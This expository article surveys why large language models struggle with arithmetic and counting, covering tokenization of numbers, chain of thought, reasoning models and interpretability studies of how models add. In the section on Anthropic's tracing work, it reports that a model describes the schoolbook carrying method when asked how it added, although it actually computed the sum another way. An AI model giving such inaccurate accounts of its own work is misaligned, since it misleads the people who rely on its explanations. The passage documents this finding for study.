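# Mathematical computation and multi-step reasoning in large language models: the limits, their causes, and what reasoning models changed

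## How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Arithmetic and long chains of reasoning are harder for such a model than ordinary prose, because a sum has one right answer and a single wrong step in a long derivation usually spoils whatever follows. Early models failed at sums that schoolchildren do on paper, while recent ones do well at competition mathematics. Much of the improvement comes from having the model write out its working before it answers.

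The effect appears even within a single model. In tests for *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal one. For addition, the scores were 76.6% and 98.4%. An answer counted as right if it matched the true result in its first 15 significant digits. Following a model as it produces a single piece of text helps show why working through a problem matters so much.

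### From text to the next token

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a group of digits; OpenAI's researchers put the average for GPT-3, their model of 2020, at about 0.7 words per token in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The usual kind of language model is autoregressive, which means that it writes one token at a time and predicts each from all the text before it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, put this compactly. Let f be the function that takes a text and returns the next token. Starting from a question x, the text grows like this:

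$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

The dot means "followed by". The model takes the text so far as input and outputs one token. That token is added to the end of the text, and the longer text becomes the next input.

Each use of f is one forward pass through the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the pass begins by turning every token, together with its position, into a list of numbers, the token's hidden state. A stack of layers then revises these hidden states. Every layer does two things to each of them: it mixes in information from other tokens, an operation known as attention, and it puts the result through a further computation. For token i in layer ℓ, attention computes a weighted average:

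$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{s(h_i^{\ell-1}, h_j^{\ell-1})}{Z_i}\, v(h_j^{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_j^{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state of token j after the previous layer, v extracts the information that token j contributes, and s scores how relevant token j is to token i. Z is the sum of the scores, so the weights add up to one. The sum stops at i because a token cannot use information from later tokens. A real transformer computes several such averages in parallel in each layer. After the last layer, an output function uses the final token's hidden state to choose the next token.

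The number of layers does not vary with the question. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) used three models from 2024, with 28, 32 and 64 layers. Each of them uses as many layers to produce a comma as to produce the first digit of a hard product. As the text grows, attention has more terms to add up, so each pass takes somewhat more computation, but the number of layers stays the same. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributed part of language models' trouble with arithmetic to the network's inability to do more computation on a harder problem before it produces an output.

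Some transformers avoid this restriction, but they remain exceptions. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, limited how many tokens a layer may process and had the network choose which ones. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a small model that runs one block of layers repeatedly, and measured when the prediction for each token stopped changing. The median token's prediction had settled by the sixth loop, while predictions for about a tenth of tokens were still changing at the eighth. Predictions for content words took longer to settle than those for spaces. So tokens differ in how much computation they can use. In the experiments of *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), models came to spend more computation on harder instances of a task, but this was not enough for them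 to succeed on input sizes outside their training.

### One sum, with and without working

A direct answer is one with no written steps before it. Its first token contains the leading digit or digits of the result, so a single forward pass has to determine them, even though they depend on the rest of the calculation. For example, 37 × 48 is 1776, the sum of the partial products 1480 and 296. The hundreds digit is 7 rather than 6 only because the tens column, 8 + 9, carries a 1.

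A direct answer takes several passes if it is several tokens long. But as Kurtulush notes, it gives the model nowhere to write intermediate results and read them back.

A model can store intermediate results by writing them down. To multiply 37 by 48, for example, it can write that 37 × 40 = 1480 and that 37 × 8 = 296, then add the two. Each step is much simpler than the full multiplication. When the model reaches the addition, 1480 and 296 are already in the text, so attention can retrieve them like any other tokens. Such intermediate steps are usually called a chain of thought.

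Writing 1480 out makes it available to more layers than keeping it in the hidden states. Attention reaches hidden states too, but each layer receives only what the layer below it produced, as the formula above shows. If the network computes 1480 in layer 20 of 32, only layers 21 to 32 can use it, at this token or any later one. Extra tokens don't lengthen that path unless they carry the result themselves. Once 1480 is written, it re-enters at the bottom of the stack, and the next pass has all 32 layers to work on it. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore describe the written token as a kind of recurrent state, a result that one step passes to the next.

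Nye and colleagues argued that writing down intermediate results also helps with precision. A hidden state can be slightly off, and small errors can compound as a computation proceeds. A written token is either 1480 or something else, so writing the result down rounds small errors away.

Researchers can test whether models really use written numbers in this way by altering them. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to multiply with written steps, then changed single values in its working. In one case, the model was computing 8493 × 7 digit by digit and had written a carry of 2 from 7 × 3 = 21. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model computed 7 × 9 + 4 = 67 instead of 7 × 9 + 2 = 65, and gave the product as 59471 instead of 59451. In multiplications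 by 1, however, the model tended to copy the other number into the result, whatever carry the researchers had inserted. When trained to answer directly, without written steps, the same model began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger products.

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the written steps as a persistent working memory but points out that nothing checks whether each step follows from the one before. If the model writes 1470 instead of 1480, later steps will use 1470.

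### The early record

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on several types of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each type. The prompt included a few solved examples that showed the answers but no working. GPT-3 made no errors adding two-digit numbers, but its accuracy on addition fell to 80.2% with three digits, 25.5% with four and between 9% and 10% with five. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplication problems, such as 37 × 48, right.

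The evidence suggests that GPT-3 was not merely recalling sums it had seen. The researchers searched its training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, in two common notations, and found only 17. Its wrong answers often left out a carried 1, which also looks more like a mistake in calculation than a failure of recall. Small models have since improved on these results. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, correctly answered every problem in a set of simple additions, again without writing out intermediate steps.

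In 2021 Nye and colleagues trained models to write out intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Models of up to a billion parameters were trained to add numbers of up to eight digits. Without the scratchpad, models of every size failed to master the task, and they failed completely on nine and ten digits. With it, models above a certain size solved the task, and accuracy on the longer sums kept rising with model size. With four worked examples in the prompt and no further training, the method also raised a 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. But when the task was to predict the output of Python programs written by people, and the training set held only 374 programming problems, the scratchpad model got 5% right and the model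 that answered directly got 10%. The training set was too small for the model to learn to write useful steps.

Word problems add the difficulty of working out what to calculate. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps each and that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. The comparison is flawed because the model could use a calculator for its arithmetic only when it wrote out the steps.

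Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a larger effect without additional training. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and the model imitated the format. This raised the GSM8K score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. PaLM had no calculator, and adding one raised its score only to 58.6%. The calculator is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect Cobbe and colleagues saw, although a weaker model may well rely on it more.

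Wei and colleagues also tried to determine what the steps contribute, using LaMDA, an older Google model that scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering, which gives it extra forward passes but stores no results, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both findings fit the idea that the steps serve as memory, though nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots. Most models below 10 billion parameters did worse with a chain of thought than without, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. On one-step problems, even the largest models gained little or did slightly worse.

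Kurtulush repeated the comparison in 2026 on 800 GSM8K problems, using the three models from 2024 mentioned above. He limited the direct answers to 32 tokens.

| Model | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, written steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family, 6B, fine-tuned | 5.2% | 20.6% (with calculator) | Cobbe and colleagues |
| GPT-3, 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM, 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
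| Llama 3.1, 8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | Kurtulush |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | Kurtulush |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | Kurtulush |

The studies used different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, Llama 3.1 was no better than the 2022 GPT-3 at answering directly, but far better when it could write out steps first. Kurtulush found that writing out steps added less than five percentage points to the score of every model he tested on multiple-choice questions that mostly require knowledge.

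### Standard models and reasoning models

All the models in the table are standard models. They can write a chain of thought when prompted, but their developers did not specially train them to write long ones. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison called the o1 models a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts that users had been trying since 2022.

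OpenAI announced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a competition for the strongest American high school students, while the company's standard model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. GSM8K had by then become too easy to distinguish the leading models. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on January 20, 2025, for anyone to download and adapt. Reasoning models, like standard ones, still produce each new token with a forward pass over the text so far.

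### Where a calculation can go wrong

A wrong answer can start in any of five places. The first is reading the numbers, since the division into tokens may split a number awkwardly. The second is the computation inside the network, where GPT-3 made carrying errors. The third is working through many steps, where one mistake can ruin the answer. Cobbe and colleagues observed that solutions that veer off course "quickly become unrecoverable", and when Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's failed solutions, 46% were almost correct except for a minor mistake.

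The model may also choose the wrong steps. When asked for the total of a $40 grocery order with a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM left out the tip and answered $53. Finally, the model may misidentify the kind of problem. When asked how many 6-inch pieces someone could cut from 4 feet of wire, the same version of PaLM correctly multiplied 4 by 6, but the answer was 8, not 24.

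## How numbers and words are split into tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. Most developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters as tokens, then repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. As a result, common words become single tokens and rare words remain split into several.

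Where a number is split depends on which strings of digits are common. Singh and Strouse showed in *Tokenization counts* (2024) that a number such as 710 might have its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary while 711 did not, so numbers of the same length were split in different places. Developers of later models used fixed rules instead. Google's PaLM and Meta's first two generations of Llama give each digit its own token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one to three digits, and their tokenizer cuts longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left.

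### Grouping digits from the left or the right

People group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567, so that the last group always contains the hundreds, tens and units. Grouping from the left breaks this pattern when numbers differ in length. Here is 1234567 + 45678 under both schemes:

| Grouping | First addend | Second addend | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 456 7 | 456 78 | 128 024 5 |
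| From the right | 1 234 567 | 45 678 | 1 280 245 |

In the first row, the token 456 appears in both addends, but it stands for 4,560 in one and 45,600 in the other. In the second row, the tokens line up by place value, so a model can add 567 and 678, write 245, carry 1 and move on to 234 and 45.

Singh and Strouse measured the difference on OpenAI's 2023 models. They gave GPT-3.5 a set of 90 random additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, each after eight solved examples. Putting commas in the numbers to force grouping from the right raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

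Separating the groups with # or $ worked about as well as commas, so the result isn't explained by commas being a familiar way to write large numbers. Adding separators or spaces without changing the grouping did not help, so the extra tokens, which give the model more forward passes, don't explain it either.

Most of GPT-3.5's errors came on problems where the answer had more digits than either addend, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The addends split into groups of three, three and one digits, but the answer splits into three, three and two, so its groups don't line up with those of the addends. On a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of this kind right. When it failed, it nearly always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the answer was as long as the longer addend, it got 844 of 900 problems right, even though most of those addends differed in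 length and so were misaligned with each other. Misalignment between the addends, as in the table above, reduced accuracy much less than misalignment between the addends and the answer. The number of carries made no clear difference.

When the solved examples showed GPT-3.5 how to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the original question included commas.

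### Number tokens in current models

Developers still split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while OpenAI's open models and newer Llama models use tokens of up to three digits. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro splits numbers into single digits, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 use groups of up to three.

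Reddy and colleagues also gave these three models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 336 arithmetic problems in various number formats. Some of the models did at least as well with commas in the usual places as without them, which fits the older result. But token boundaries can't explain the differences between formats. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 922,436.38 and 922.436,38 into the same groups of digits, yet when the models had to answer in the question's format, they did best with the first format and worst with the second, which is common in Europe. In samples of training text, many of the digit groups separated by periods were internet addresses rather than quantities.

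*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still calls number tokenization a "persistent bottleneck", but the studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024. Comparing finished models can't show how much tokenization matters, because the models differ in many other ways.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, avoided this difficulty by training small transformers that differed only in their tokens. The models added three-digit numbers, and the researchers varied the tokens of the question and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, whether the numbers in the question were split into digits or kept whole. Models that wrote the answer as one token learned less reliably. They had to work out all three digits in one forward pass, and when they got the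 token wrong, training didn't show which digit was wrong. Among the best versions of these models, splitting the question into digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, so the tokens of the question mattered too.

These differences complicate comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 did not mention that the models they compared split numbers into tokens differently.

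### Digit order and position

As 37 × 48 showed, the leading digits of a result can depend on carries from the right. If a model writes the units first, so that the sum of 347 and 285 appears as 236 instead of 632, it has already worked through the columns that determine each carry. Researchers who train small models on addition often reverse the numbers for this reason, although numbers in ordinary text are not reversed.

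A model also has to match digits of the same place value, and the usual ways of representing position make this difficult. One common method numbers tokens from the start of the text. In 1234 + 1234, the digits of the first number then have positions 1 to 4 and those of the second have positions 6 to 9, so the positions don't directly show that both 4s are in the ones place.

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead numbered the digits within each number, so that both numbers have positions 1 to 4. Each position has its own "Abacus embedding", a list of numbers that the model learns in training and includes in the digit's first hidden state.

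Numbers longer than those in training pose a further problem, because a model trained only on numbers of up to 20 digits has never learned an embedding for position 21. During training, McLeish and colleagues therefore started counting positions at a random number between 1 and 100, so that a 20-digit number might take up positions 73 to 92. Their models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, written with the units digit first, and then got 92.9% of additions with longer numbers, of up to 100 digits, right. A version that ran its layers repeatedly reached 99.1%. The method worked on numbers six times as long as those in training, compared with a previous record of two and a half times. The results suggest that position embeddings are one obstacle to adding longer numbers, but these models were trained only on arithmetic and similar exercises, so the results don't show that general language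 models have overcome it.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Language models became known for saying that "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. The usual explanation is that the model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than letter by letter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K.

But a model can learn from its training text how words are spelled. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters how many letters various strings contain. A word's letters are least visible to a model when the word is a single token, yet without written reasoning the models got 43 of 44 such words right. Accuracy was 46.2% for words of six or more tokens, partly because those words are longer. The split itself also seems to matter, because random strings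 of the same lengths, which break into shorter tokens, were usually easier than English words. Gemma 4 31B, for example, received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and counted 11 letters instead of 10.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models store information about a word's letters whatever the prompt asks. It also found a second signal in later layers that depends on the question and grows with model size. A model can therefore miscount letters it has already identified. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models did little better than chance at counting letters, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. Tokens may make counting harder, but they don't explain why these models kept giving the same answer.

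Reasoning models can get around the problem by spelling the word out, which gives each letter its own token. By late 2025 the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. These examples come from a few deliberate attempts to trip the models up, so they don't show how often the models fail. But they suggest that a correct answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model can count letters, especially since the paper also reports signs that developers had trained recent models on that question.

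A model can also make mistakes after spelling a word out letter by letter. In an example from *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a model spelled out "strawberrry" and correctly counted four r's. It then recalled the normal spelling, wrongly claimed that this had two r's, and expressed doubt about its count. The familiar word interfered with the count, and this kind of interference extends well beyond spelling.

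### Ranking 9.11 above 9.9

Another well-known error is to rank 9.11 above 9.9 or 9.8. Tokenization may contribute to this error, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists tokenization among four main causes of language models' trouble with numbers. If 9.11 splits into 9, a point and 11, a model may compare 11 with 9 and find it larger. But Qwen 2.5 7B makes the same kind of error, even though its tokenizer gives each digit its own token and so never presents 11 as a unit. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows this model comparing 9.11 with 9.8 in writing. It finds the whole-number parts equal, then concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. That rule works for chapter numbers and software versions but not for decimals.

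The text around the numbers can also change the answer. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B always ranked 9.11 above 9.8 in a question-and-answer format and never did so in a plainer format, although the tokens for the numbers were the same in both. The model ranked 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats, even though they split in the same way as 9.8 and 9.11. When Sandoval copied the attention output of the tenth layer from the plainer format into the question-and-answer format, the model answered correctly.

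A model's hidden states can encode which of two numbers is larger even when its answer is wrong. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. But when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² versus 580, seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier that used only the models' hidden states picked the larger number more than 90% of the time. The much larger GPT-4.1, a standard model, answered 94.2% correctly.

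Written steps help if they follow the right method. In an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, correctly compares 8.11 with 8.9 by rewriting 8.9 as 8.90.

### Counting the items in a list

A model can count the items in a list without looking inside words, and using more tokens per item doesn't necessarily make the task harder. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models, built on releases from 2024 and early 2025, the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for each count as a single number. Every model did better on random strings than on common words, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens. If tokens were still the main obstacle, the random strings should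 have been harder. But random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

The models made different kinds of errors. Several Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one. On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5 32B counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was nearly always too low, and OLMo 2 32B's errors clustered around a few mid-sized numbers. A shared difficulty in reading the lists would probably not produce such different patterns. When a model answered wrongly, a simple classifier could still recover the true count from its hidden states 85% to 96% of the time.

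The same error can need different repairs in different models. Rescaling the output of part of a late layer corrected 20% to 25% of errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma.

The models did far better when told to list the items before answering. Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B then got at least 97% right. Training on written reasoning was not enough by itself. With the ordinary prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still did much worse on odd counts, and it got 45% of the common-word lists right, compared with 70% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Ait Hou and colleagues did not test the model trained on R1's reasoning with instructions to list the items first.

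Newer open models also benefit unevenly from reasoning. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen 3.6 27B whether strings were palindromes. Turning on its reasoning mode raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four.

Long counts remain very hard for models of this size. The hardest task was to copy the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, which can require counting thousands of characters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning, had the best score, 6.75%. Larni and colleagues recommend leaving such tasks to ordinary software.

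## How models add and multiply without written steps

A model's hidden states can contain the right count or comparison even when its answer is wrong, so answers alone don't show how it calculates. Interpretability researchers examine the hidden states and change parts of them to see how the answer changes. Their studies of addition mostly use numbers that fit into a single token, which avoids the complication of numbers split across several tokens.

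### Rough size and last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One path estimates the size of the answer, and the other finds the last digit exactly. The model does not recall the sum from a memorised table or use the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

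For 36 + 59, the estimate is near 92. On the other path, the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method needs no separate carry, because the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers. But the estimate must be within about 5 of the true sum, or the answer will be off by 10.

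The researchers checked the two paths by suppressing parts of the hidden states. When they suppressed the signal for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The match with 9 + 9 may be partly luck, since suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. In both cases, disrupting the last-digit path left the tens digit correct.

When asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to add in a single pass without such guidance. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of what it did. The researchers' method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

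### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models store numbers. They tested three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, a 2021 model, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers, some components rise steadily as the number grows, while others repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and described the hidden state of a number a with nine quantities:

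$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

C is a matrix fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock with T hours. Combining a circle with the steadily rising component makes a helix. A description in terms of sine and cosine waves is a Fourier representation.

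On these clock faces, adding means turning the hand forward. On the ten-hour face, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, and moving forward 9 hours from 6 leads to 5. On the hundred-hour face, moving forward 59 hours from 36 leads to 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that all three models add this way, using what earlier work on very small networks called the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

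To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they saved the hidden state of the first number in one sum, then gave the model a sum with a different first number. They replaced that number's hidden state with a version of the saved one rebuilt from the nine quantities. This raised the score of the original sum's answer by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the saved state unchanged and 3.09 when they rebuilt it from a polynomial with as many terms. The nine quantities therefore contain most of what the model uses for addition. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the nine quantities recovered only 5.16 of 7.86 points. A general-purpose compression of the same size recovered 6.65, so the helix leaves out something that matters for multiplication.

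A model that stored numbers along a straight line would have to place them extremely precisely, because a slight error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along that line gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. A clock face with two hours puts 94 and 96 on the opposite side from 95, which makes them easier to tell apart.

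The circles may also explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it answered with a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the final stage, where the model turns the helix into an answer. Numbers that are 10 apart share the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle with period 100 and the linear component distinguish them. A forgotten carry, which GPT-3's errors had resembled, could also make an answer 10 too low, but sums that require a carry were no more common among these errors than elsewhere.

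### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons, which are units in the part of a layer that follows attention. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state by adding a fixed list of numbers to that state, which can raise the scores of particular answers.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158, but also those of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them raise the score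 of 158 at once.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules of this kind. Removing every neuron that followed a given rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Several rules apply to each problem, so the model can usually still solve it after losing one. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed neurons belonging to several rules that applied to the same problem. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

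Saved versions of Pythia from different points in its training also depended on these rules. The rules already accounted for most of the arithmetic in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, so they don't appear to have replaced an earlier method.

The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, so a lack of suitable rules doesn't explain its failures. But the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

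### One method or many

The two studies of open models report similar findings, as expected since both include GPT-J and Pythia. In both, attention brings the numbers together at the last token, later layers do the calculation, and a small fraction of the neurons does most of the computation. Their descriptions can also fit the same neuron. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, and its response is also a wave with a period of 10. Anthropic's two paths are consistent with these findings, since the short periods determine the last digit, while the period of 100 and the rising component give the rough size.

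Researchers disagree about whether these findings describe a single method. Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features are only one part of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate its central step, which combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the models use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method. Llama was by far the most accurate of the three, so the evidence for the Clock algorithm is strongest in the two less accurate models.

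Goodfire's more recent *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that also adds numbers on circles, using periods of 2, 5 and 10 in parallel. For 6 + 8, they produce 0, 4 and 4, the remainders when 14 is divided by 2, 5 and 10. The model also uses these neurons for dates. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

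The researchers changed which month the model named by changing positions on the circles. They had to make the signals many times stronger than normal, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model usually relies on this mechanism. Still, the model uses the same neurons for sums and months, which is easier to explain if those neurons perform a general operation than if each encodes a separate fact about sums. Llama may well have both this shared mechanism and many narrower rules.

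Small networks trained only to add can learn a method much closer to a textbook algorithm. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different procedures for different positions. It did badly on one rare kind of sum. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a network whose method they could verify completely, including the rare cases. The studies of pretrained models have not verified a complete method in this way, and Llama 3.1 8B got 2% of its sums of numbers below 100 wrong.

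### Why multiplication is harder

Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0, so that 37 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 3. The digits c of the product then follow from

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad t_k = r_{k-1} + s_k, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \frac{t_k - c_k}{10}$$

Here s is the sum of the digit products that belong in column k, r is the carry, which starts at zero, and t is the column's total including the carry from the column to its right. For 37 × 48, the calculation runs as follows:

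| Column k | Digit products | With the carry added | Digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 52 | 57 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 1776.

Adding two numbers involves one pair of digits per column and a carry of at most 1. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves up to four digit products per column and a carry that can reach 35. The fourth digit from the right of the answer depends on 10 of the 16 digit products, four in its own column and six that can affect it through carries from the columns to its right.

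A rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to add 36 and 59, but they narrow down a product much less. Knowing that 37 × 48 is about 1,800 and ends in 6 still leaves 1776, 1786, 1796, 1806 and others. A product of two four-digit numbers has up to eight digits. The size of the two numbers largely determines the first digits, and a few digit products determine the last ones, but the middle digits depend on almost all the digits of both numbers.

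### A network that fails and one that succeeds

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. Each network had two layers with four attention heads per layer. The researchers wrote every number with the units digit first to make carrying easier. A network trained in the standard way, on questions and answers alone, still got fewer than 1% of the products right. It got about 81% of the individual digits right, and neither figure improved when training continued from 13 passes through the data to 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

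Another network of the original size learned from the same problems through implicit chain of thought, which Deng and colleagues had developed earlier. At first, its training examples included the written steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48 + 360, followed by the running sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps until only the question and answer remained, so the network had to do more and more of the calculation in its hidden states. After 13 passes, it got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

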